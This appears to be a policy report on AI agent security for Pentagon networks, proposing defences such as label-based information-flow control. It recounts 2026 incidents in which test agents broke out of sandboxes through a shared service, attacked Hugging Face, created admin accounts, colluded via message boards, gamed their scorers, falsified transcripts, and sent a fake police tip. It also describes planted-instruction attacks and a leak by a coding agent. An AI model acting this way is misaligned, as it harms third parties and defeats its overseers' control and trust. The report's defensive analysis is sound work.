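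If a foreign state has stolen the weights of a model that the Pentagon uses to run an agent, it can test thousands of planted instructions on its own copy until one works reliably. It can then put that instruction into a document that it expects American analysts to collect. The Pentagon would see none of the failed attempts. A developer's poor security can therefore weaken a defence ministry's agent on an isolated network, even if the network has no connection to the developer. This is another reason to limit what the agent can open.

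### What carries over to a defence network

Wajsgras wrote "if true" because the reports were still unconfirmed, and Anthropic's August account has since removed most of that doubt. It is less clear whether an incident on a commercial service has much relevance to networks with far stricter access, and the answer differs for each weakness the group used.

Vendor staff are a risk because people who install, test or repair a system often need wider access than its ordinary users. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and OpenAI's agreement puts cleared engineers alongside government staff. The contractor in the Discord group evaluated models, and the Pentagon also needs each new model evaluated before it goes onto a network. The key used in April gave access to several models. A tester's account should give access only to the model under test and should expire when the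 test ends.

Shared credentials are also a problem on defence networks, where people log in with smart cards but programs usually identify themselves to each other with keys or digital certificates. Suppose forty analysts use an agent that sends all their requests to the model under one key. Anyone who copies the key, perhaps an administrator or a second agent that has read a planted instruction, can then send requests that look like theirs. The service would accept the requests, and the log would show only the agent's name. The Five Eyes agencies' advice to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials would make a copied key less useful, and the network could also refuse a key sent from the wrong machine.

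On an isolated network, teams may be even more tempted to rely on an unpublished address, because everyone who could guess it already has a clearance. For example, a team might set up an agent for one compartment and give it an address that ends in the project's name. A colleague on another project might find it by changing the last word in the address of their own agent. If the agent answers anyone who reaches it, need-to-know restrictions fail even though nobody has broken in. To prevent this, the agent only has to check who is asking before it answers.

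Slow detection could be worse on a classified network. The Discord group's requests for simple websites would presumably have received very low risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, because the requests were harmless even though the group had no right to make them. Detecting such misuse requires comparing each request with the person or program entitled to make it, and looking for a key that appears on an unfamiliar machine or suddenly opens a new model. A single request is often not enough to show this. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against its customers, and found several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. This is partly why the company wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. On an isolated network, only the government could keep and read such records.

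Unauthorised access would also be harder to end quickly on a classified network. In April, Anthropic itself could disable the key as soon as it knew of the misuse. A developer whose model ran on a classified network would have to reach an official who could act, and that official might first have to find out which operations depended on the key.

### What does not carry over

The Discord group could try addresses from a home computer, but nobody can reach an isolated network that way. An outsider would need a terminal inside a guarded building, or help from someone who has one. A stolen password would not be enough to log in as an analyst, because the network also requires the analyst's smart card. These barriers would have stopped the group, whatever its members knew about the format of addresses.

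Vendors with uneven standards screened the people who worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, whereas people on SIPRNet hold a government clearance and may go to prison for a leak. This makes casual sharing much less likely but does not rule it out. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard with a top-secret clearance, for posting classified documents to a private Discord group. He too seems to have wanted mainly to impress people online. A clearance also does not limit how much a user who misuses access can take.

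Isolation also protects only some of the Pentagon's AI. GenAI.mil, with its three million potential users, is more like the commercial service in April than like SIPRNet, although its users have smart cards. A group like the one on Discord would have a better chance of getting into GenAI.mil than into SIPRNet if one of its members worked for a defence contractor.

A similar breach on a secret network would do more damage. In April the group gained access to the model but got no customer data. A spy on a secret network would have little use for the model itself and would want the reports it can search. Two weeks of unnoticed access to the port agent from the first section could reveal which informants an agency has at the port, and disabling the key afterwards would not protect those informants. The April incident is therefore weak evidence that such a breach is likely on an isolated network,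 but it is a good reason to ask how long one would last.

The April incident is also weak evidence for the cross-domain products that Wajsgras recommends, because it was a failure of identity and permissions. The group had a key that the service accepted, and it moved nothing between classification levels. A cross-domain device at the edge of a secret network would not detect someone using a copied key inside that network. Such devices are valuable for other reasons, including inspecting models and documents on their way in.

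### Attacks with a capable model from outside

A defence ministry could control its own agents perfectly and still face outsiders who attack its networks with a capable model. After the April incident, Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got into Mythos, "it's already been breached by China". That does not follow, because the group had help from a contractor and nobody has published evidence that China did the same. But his guess is reasonable, because a foreign intelligence service can offer a contractor more than a Discord group can, and a developer at level 3 can't reliably stop such a service.

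The danger would exist even without a leak. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones and predicts that China will have a model as good as Mythos within months. ai.rud.is already rates GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, as capable as Mythos 5, though this is an untested opinion. If either is right, restricting the preview gives defenders months at best. Attackers can also do a good deal with commercially available models. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude.

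Events later in 2026 suggest that attackers may not need a tool nearly as capable as Mythos. In early December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaching systems at several US agencies with Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. Artex works largely by flooding targets with attempts to exploit known but unpatched flaws. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that intruders using it had in some cases gained privileged access in less than three hours.

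The evidence about these breaches is incomplete. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect Artex to the government breaches or blame them on China, which denies involvement. The breached CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information, and a US official told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved. The attacks are therefore a warning mainly for internet-connected networks, such as those that carry CUI, and are not evidence that an AI tool has crossed an air gap.

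An air gap does not protect against a different threat that the NSA raised on 2 December. The agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Encrypted links join the sites of a classified network, which are often far apart. ProtoThema notes that foreign spy agencies may be storing encrypted traffic now to decrypt when better methods arrive. If they succeed, they could read years of traffic from an isolated network without entering it.

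Isolated networks may also be slow to benefit from Glasswing. When Mozilla repairs a flaw that Mythos has found, most copies of Firefox update themselves within days, but copies on an isolated network stay vulnerable until somebody installs the new version. In the meantime, the repair can increase the risk to those copies, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The attacker would still need a way in, such as an insider, an infected storage device or an agent that obeys a planted instruction. Once inside, an attacker with even a modest tool like Artex would have plenty of known flaws to try. Security repairs therefore need a faster route onto these networks than new models do.

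## A contractor's coding agent on NIPRNet

In April 2026 a contractor's access helped outsiders use a restricted AI model. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a later allegation about a contractor, which Vittoria Elliott reported for WIRED, a technology magazine, on 29 October. Her unnamed sources said that a contractor at Accenture, a consulting and technology company, had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a sensitive Pentagon system. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months.

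### What the sources allege

Several intelligence agencies use the system, which runs on NIPRNet and holds CUI. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* calls it a production environment, meaning a live system. The contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This reportedly gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent then saved its code into the system on the contractor's behalf.

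The agent needed the internet for this work, and while connected it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but said NIST had flagged it as high-risk. A flaw there could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials, though there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it here. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), adds that one source did not know whether the site had kept the data. If it had, anyone who broke into the site might find an administrator's working password.

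WIRED's sources do not allege that the agent reached SIPRNet or JWICS, and the magazine found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not name the investigators. IBTimes UK points out that Accenture also did not say whether it denied that the connection and the data transfer had happened. A company could accept that someone had connected an agent and still consider the allegations of wrongdoing baseless. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems.

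Later news stories add little corroboration, because they rely on WIRED's sources. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the credential leak "confirmed", but the other accounts say only that the agent appears to have sent the credentials. The Pentagon's network logs could probably show whether it did.

### The controls that should have stopped it

If the sources are right, several security controls failed or were missing, and most of them have little to do with AI.

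The contractor used a personal account, so Accenture and the Pentagon could not control its settings and probably could not see its history. Claude Code also normally sends what it reads to a model on Anthropic's servers, so the system's code, and perhaps some CUI, would have left the network even if the agent had never contacted the website. Blocking every program not on an approved list would have stopped Claude Code from starting on a Pentagon machine. Administrators have long used such lists to block ordinary software. If the contractor ran the agent on their own computer, the system would also have had to refuse connections from machines the Pentagon does not manage.

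A ban alone is a weaker control. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the restriction as covering customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Code for a Pentagon system would presumably count. But WIRED dates the incident only to earlier in 2026, so the agent may have started before the ban. Either way, an approved coding agent with the same login could have done the same harm. The Pentagon's own use of Claude was much more limited. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says it was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent.

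The next failure was the use of a borrowed login. A password is easy to paste into a program, unlike the secret key inside a smart card, which is hard to copy. Short-lived credentials would soon have been useless to anyone who found them on the website. eSecurity Planet's *Accenture Confirms Breach After Hacker Claims 35GB Data Theft* recommends them after a separate incident. The Pentagon could also have withheld administrator rights from the account the contractor used for writing code.

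The Five Eyes agencies' advice to give each agent its own identity is specific to AI, but it would have helped little here because nobody had registered the agent. An unapproved agent using a borrowed login looks like the login's owner. Separate identities for agents therefore work only if people cannot easily lend agents their logins.

How the agent got around the login checks is unclear. One common weakness is that a system checks a user carefully at login and then issues a token, a temporary pass that any program holding it can use. The system could ask for the smart card and PIN again before it creates a server, for example, much as banks do when a logged-in customer makes a large payment. This control also predates AI agents, but agents make it more useful, because the check takes a person a few seconds and stops a program working alone. It would still fail if the contractor entered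 the PIN each time without looking at what the agent was about to do.

NIPRNet connects to the internet so that staff can use email and browsers. An environment for writing intelligence software needs far fewer outside connections. If the environment had allowed only a short list of destinations, the agent could not have reached the website. It also could not have reached Anthropic's servers, which it needed to run. Blocking only the sites NIST has flagged would be easier but would miss risky sites NIST has not yet flagged.

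Restricting outside connections can stop an agent's action even if nobody predicted it. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) describes a November letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited such a case, reported by the AI company Cohere. During testing, a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to contact a server in China. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. The senators noted that the episode does not establish deliberate malice.

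The unapproved agent ran unnoticed for two months, about four times as long as the Discord group had access to Mythos. It was hard to detect partly because the contractor's job was to write code and start servers, so a log of those actions under the contractor's name would look normal. Monitoring software would have to track how the work was done, flagging signs such as dozens of changes within minutes or activity while the contractor was asleep. Security teams already look for odd behaviour in accounts, but they need to learn which patterns suggest an agent. Regular traffic to an AI company's servers would have been easier to spot.

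Sharing a login is more dangerous when the borrower is an agent. A colleague who borrowed the contractor's login would have broken the same rules, but would probably have hesitated before giving an administrator's password to an outside website. An agent may send the password because a tool prompts for it, or because an attacker has planted an instruction to send it. The AI-specific remedy is to have separate software log in for the agent, so that the password never appears in the text the model works on.

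### The 72-hour reporting rule

WIRED's sources say Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government and that its staff did not treat it as severe or urgent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, WIRED reported that Pentagon employees and federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of discovery.

The rule for contractors is narrower than this suggests. It is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the government's general procurement rules. As IBTimes UK explains, the clause requires a report only from contractors who are subject to it, and only if an incident affects at least one of three things:

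- a contractor information system that the clause covers
- covered defence information
- the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support

The system in WIRED's story apparently belonged to the Pentagon, so it may not count as a contractor's system. The second condition fits better, because covered defence information broadly includes CUI that a contractor handles for the Pentagon. An administrator's password on an outside website would put such information at risk. Accenture could reply that nobody has shown that any CUI left the system.

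It is not publicly known whether the clause applied or whether Accenture breached it. To decide, an investigator would need the contract, the date the company discovered the agent, and a record of any later report. The discovery date could be disputed, because the contractor knew about the connection from the first day but the company may have learned of it only two months later. If the 72 hours begin when the company finds out, an unapproved agent can run for months before any report is due.

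Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this is "absolutely one that would need to be reported". He also described the conflicting pressures on contractors, who must deliver quickly and cheaply but may lose work if they admit to a breach. Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, nearly $605 million of it with the Pentagon. Any large contractor would have a motive to hide a breach, though this is not evidence that Accenture did so. That motive is a good reason for the Pentagon to monitor its own systems closely enough to find an unapproved agent without waiting for the contractor to report it.

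### How code could carry the problem to a classified network

Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS, according to WIRED. An attacker with the leaked password could log in and add a few lines of malicious code to a tool under development. The air gap would not keep that code off the classified networks, because the Pentagon's own staff would transfer the tool themselves.

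Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker who teaches at the security consultancy IANS, warned that such code might behave normally on NIPRNet and maliciously on SIPRNet. The added lines could, for example, check the network's name and do nothing until they are running on SIPRNet. They would have trouble sending secrets out from there, but they could delete records or give another user more access.

凤凰网 also reports that Williams has doubts about static testing, in which a program examines code for weaknesses without running it. Static testing is good at finding known kinds of mistakes, but a deliberate back door may not contain one. A line that gives an extra account administrator rights can be valid code, and only someone who knows which accounts should exist will see that it is wrong. Static testing can also miss logic errors that an agent makes without any attacker being involved. Agents also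 write code much faster than people can review it.

Human supervision of outsiders' work on Pentagon systems had already proved weak without AI. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* revealed in 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the department's systems, supervised by "digital escorts". The escorts were US citizens with security clearances, but they often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the engineers were doing. One told ProPublica that they trusted the work was not malicious but "really can't tell". A reviewer who has a clearance but does not understand a coding agent's work has the same problem.

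A second person who does understand the code should therefore approve each change before it moves to a classified network. The tool should also have few permissions there, to limit what a back door the reviewer missed could reach. Both precautions apply to code from any source.

If the allegation is true, reviewers also have to check the code the agent wrote during those two months. The system would have recorded the agent's changes under the contractor's name, so they might have to examine everything saved under that name and trace whatever had moved elsewhere. There is no report that any of the code reached a classified network.

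### How unclassified details could reveal a secret

Information can also matter to classified work without any code crossing the air gap. Williams gave the example of the locations of hazardous materials and the weaknesses of the places that store them. Each may be unclassified alone, but an attacker could use them together to choose a target. The old rule on compilations addresses this risk. A system shared by several intelligence agencies is likely to hold such details together, and an intruder with an administrator's password could search all of it at once, although nobody has reported that this happened.

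The network map may do more lasting damage than the passwords, because the Pentagon can change a password in minutes but would take far longer to rearrange a network. Triner told WIRED that a map could help an attacker identify important systems and see how they connect. It might also show which systems developers use to test code for classified networks, which would make the first danger worse.

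### What has happened since

No inquiry into the allegation seems to have become public, nor does any fuller response from the Pentagon or Accenture. In a letter of 18 November, Cantwell and Rounds made a general request to the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Standards for approved agents would do little about an agent that a contractor connects privately.

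The FBI was more open about a different incident that autumn. *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed a contractor who had not installed an available fix. The intrusion may have exposed sensitive information about FBI employees. Nobody has established a link between that contractor and the one in WIRED's story.

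Accenture is still taking on AI work for national security customers. On 1 December, Accenture Federal Services (2026), its subsidiary for US government work, announced a partnership with Reflection, one of the companies in the Pentagon's May agreements. The subsidiary is bringing Reflection's models to a national security customer's air-gapped systems, and more than 5,000 of its own developers and engineers will have access to Reflection's Beam model. A model that runs inside the network could remove one reason for developers to use a personal account, because they could automate their coding without the internet, but they could still give the model an administrator's login.

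## Agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026

If the allegation is true, a contractor connected the coding agent to NIPRNet. Between July and October 2026, AI developers, a British government institute and outside researchers described a different kind of incident, in which agents did things their own operators had not intended or had tried to prevent. Nearly all the agents were being tested or trained. Any plan for agents on a classified network depends on whether they stay inside the boundaries set for them, and these disclosures are the best public evidence on that question.

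### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

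The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet, and agents exploited flaws in that service. An internal research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells to customers.

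The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. Those that used the board had often received an unsolvable task by mistake. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined the attack even when they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

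METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says its report notes any important redactions. METR had so much text to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". In a letter of 9 September to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. METR praised the access it received, but its review did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response.

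*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

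### Boundaries that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual classifiers and monitoring were off, though the models kept their safety training.

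The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database in four runs and continued each time after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing a trend from three cases and describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the open internet connection, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real.

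OpenAI reported that one of its models had also reached a real site through a misconfiguration in the same testing environment at Irregular, and had found and used credentials to operate that site. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, where developers remove safeguards in environments they control less well than anyone assumed. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

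The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, again with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, spread across about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

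AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some used it for other purposes. None broke out of the sandbox. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route. But agents also misused their access in some runs where the instructions were sound. This may be the most relevant of the three disclosures for a classified network, because an agent there will also have legitimate access that it can misuse.

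### Government websites

In the cases on government systems, the agents were mostly looking up facts or practising on web forms. They did far less damage than the agents in the hacking exercises, but these cases show that an agent can act outside its test environment without being told to attack anything.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and got around its access restrictions, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports his account and adds that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

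*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a U.S. Department of Education site on 17 June. They included a crude hacking attempt, which failed. The requests match a public test question about school counsellors and bullying, so the agents had probably been asked only to find a statistic. Many carried a tag beginning with "oai", but OpenAI had not confirmed the hacking attempt when the Los Angeles Times published *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*.

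OpenAI did confirm other cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that one of its agents used login details it found exposed online to get data from the Census Bureau. Others copied public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The data was public in each case, and the agencies reported no exposure of non-public information. Cable and colleagues also list the Department of War among the bodies whose public websites agents probed, but they could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible for all of this activity.

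The Census case would be more serious on a secret network. Staff sometimes leave passwords in old documents and shared folders, and an agent that searches everything may find one. If the agent treats a working password as permission, it can open whatever the password's owner could.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 9 October. A Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that all 20 were incomplete and that the department did not process them. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Mythos 5 tried to pull data from a state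 agency for a statistics task without paying the fee required of visitors.

In one of Anthropic's examples of such a mistake, a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. It could not use the practice version, so it found and submitted the real form. Anthropic did not name the agency.

### How long discovery and notification took

| Case | When the agents acted | When the operator noticed | When the affected party heard |
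|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, after finding the intrusion itself |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for the two it could reach |
| AISI's cyber exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its account |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Not public | 10 September |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Not public | 25 September, from outside researchers |
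| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |

Reports disagree on the dates of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in 2026. If the official is right, 14 months passed before the department heard about the first 19.

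AISI was quickest because its security staff were monitoring outbound traffic. An alert about unusual traffic led them to the agent within minutes, and they stopped every run within an hour. But by then the first unsanctioned actions were up to three days old, because nothing was monitoring the exercise itself as it ran.

Organisations often did not notice agents' activity on their systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions, and the Department of Education said it had found no effect on its systems. An agency therefore cannot rely on a database's owner to report misuse by an agent.

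### What an air gap would and would not have stopped

An air gap would have stopped most of these actions, because an agent confined to SIPRNet cannot file a visa form or attack a public platform. But OpenAI's sandboxes also had no direct internet connection, and the agents got out through a shared service. The nearest equivalents to that service on a classified network are the cross-domain solutions and the servers that bring in software updates. These need at least as much protection as the agents' own machines, because every agent may be able to reach them.

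The Hugging Face agents and others also attacked OpenAI's systems from inside its network. On 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research infrastructure, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An air gap around the network would not have separated the agents from these systems, because both were inside it. Compartments on a secret network also depend on internal permissions, so an agent with administrator rights there could open reports it had no approval to see.

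An earlier episode at OpenAI, in May, involved no stolen access rights. An agent in training could not reach a file its task required, so it left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. If the port agent were refused a report from a closed compartment, it could leave a similar note in a shared folder, and an agent working for an approved analyst could find the note and post the report. Both agents would have stayed within their own permissions, but the report would have left its compartment. Only a rule limiting what the second agent may send, based on what it has read, would prevent this.

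The test results are probably a poor forecast of how agents will behave in deployment, because most of the serious incidents involved agents that had been told to break into something, with safeguards off and sometimes with a task that had no solution. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Neither claim has been publicly tested on these incidents, but both are plausible. The one-in-five rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise is therefore very weak evidence of how an agent would behave when drafting reports for an analyst who reads them.

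Two of the test conditions could nevertheless recur on a classified network. The first is reduced safeguards. Claude Gov had a monitor that could not intervene, Google has reportedly agreed to change its filters at the government's request, and a military cyber unit needs models that are willing to look for security flaws. The second is an impossible task. Need-to-know rules restrict access to information, so agents working under them will often lack a file they need to complete a task. Before deployment, testers should withhold something essential from an agent and see whether it reports the problem or tries to get around the restriction.

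### Isolation, logs and notice

Anthropic relied on its partner's isolation without testing it. An authorising official is in much the same position when accepting a supplier's assurance that an agent has no outside connection. It takes little effort to use the agent's own account to try to reach an outside address, a neighbouring compartment and another agent's memory, and to repeat this after every change. Such a test would very probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular before any model used it.

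OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. The company's rebuilt service kept them off the internet for about two days. OpenAI concludes that each barrier needs others that work independently of it, and that organisations should have their own agents attack their defences continuously. On a classified network, such testing would place an agent skilled at breaking in next to the secrets. Running the agent against a copy of the network filled with invented reports would be safer.

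The logs were mostly good enough to reveal the incidents, but nobody had read them in time. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its review, although evidence of the earliest of these had been in the logs since April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review missed a case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another party's system. Anthropic found it only after extending the search, which eventually covered 481 million transcripts. People cannot read that many, so software has to search them first, and operators have to decide in advance what it should look for.

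Agents may also tamper with records of their own actions. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to falsify or delete their transcripts because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check those transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. This supports the Five Eyes agencies' advice to keep logs inaccessible to agents.

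Logs are also useful only if someone acts on them. The staff who saw OpenAI's alert in June understood roughly what was happening and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A commander might reject that rule for an agent that is defending a network under attack, but it is reasonable for an agent that summarises reports.

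Developers had no agreed rule about whom to tell when agents acted outside their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying that the AI community does not "yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. In September the company admitted that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that Altman conceded some disclosures had been slower than he would have liked, and said OpenAI was dealing with incidents in order of severity. That order is sensible for an investigation but a poor basis for deciding when to warn a government, because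 the government may know better than the developer how sensitive a portal is.

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" but, as PJ Media notes, named no penalty. The demand is addressed to companies, but a developer that cannot see into an isolated network cannot report incidents there. The Pentagon would have to detect the incident and tell the agency whose information the agent had exposed, and that agency might have only hours to warn a source.

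None of these disclosures or news reports describes a change the Pentagon made in response, although agents had probed its public websites. The NSA helped write the October practices on control incidents, but those are voluntary.

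## Making an agent obey classification labels

In May 2026 an OpenAI agent that could not reach a file asked other agents to upload it, a request that permission checks alone would not block. Information-flow control adds rules on what an agent may pass on after it has read something. Each piece of data carries a label. Ordinary software works out the label of anything an agent makes from that data and refuses to send the result to anyone the label excludes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts this with access control, a "gate" that only decides whether the agent may have a resource.

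This technical proposal for securing agents is the closest to how classified systems already work, because classified documents have to carry labels anyway. The model still plans and writes, but it does not decide which information may go where.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, working for the US Air Force, developed the classic rules in 1973, when people with different clearances were beginning to share computers. One danger was a program that ran with a user's full rights and copied secrets to a less protected file without the user's knowledge. An agent that obeys a planted instruction poses much the same danger.

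A label in their model consists of a level *l* and a set of compartments *C*. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

(l₁, C₁) dominates (l₂, C₂) if and only if l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

TOP SECRET/{A} therefore dominates SECRET/{A}, but it does not dominate CONFIDENTIAL/{B}, because its compartments do not include B. The two main rules apply to a subject *s*, which is a person or program, and an object *o*, such as a file or message. *L* stands for the label of each:

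- *s* may read *o* only if L(s) dominates L(o)
- *s* may write to *o* only if L(o) dominates L(s)

Security engineers often call these rules "no read up" and "no write down". The second is awkward for people, since it would prevent a general from emailing a private. People can keep a secret while writing about something else, so the security model lets them work under a label below their clearance. Nobody can rely on a language model not to reveal text it has just read, so the strict rule suits agents better than people.

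When an agent combines sources, the software gives the result the lowest label that dominates all of them, which is called the join:

(l₁, C₁) ⊔ (l₂, C₂) = (max(l₁, l₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

### A message that the software refuses

Suppose the analyst in the port task holds a clearance for SECRET/{A,B}. Compartment A covers reports on the port and B covers ship tracking. The software checks what the agent reads against the analyst's clearance. It checks what the agent sends against the label of the agent's context (all the text the model is working on).

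| Step | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst types an unclassified request | UNCLASSIFIED/{} | Allowed |
| The agent reads a report marked SECRET/{A} | SECRET/{A} | Allowed |
| The agent reads a ship record marked CONFIDENTIAL/{B} | SECRET/{A,B} | Allowed |
| The agent sends a message to a colleague cleared for SECRET/{A} | SECRET/{A,B} | Refused |

The colleague's level is high enough, but {A} does not include B. The software would refuse even if the message never mentioned the ship, because it compares labels and does not judge the text. For the same reason, a planted instruction cannot change the result, however it is worded. A cross-domain solution would not have caught this message, because both people are on the same network.

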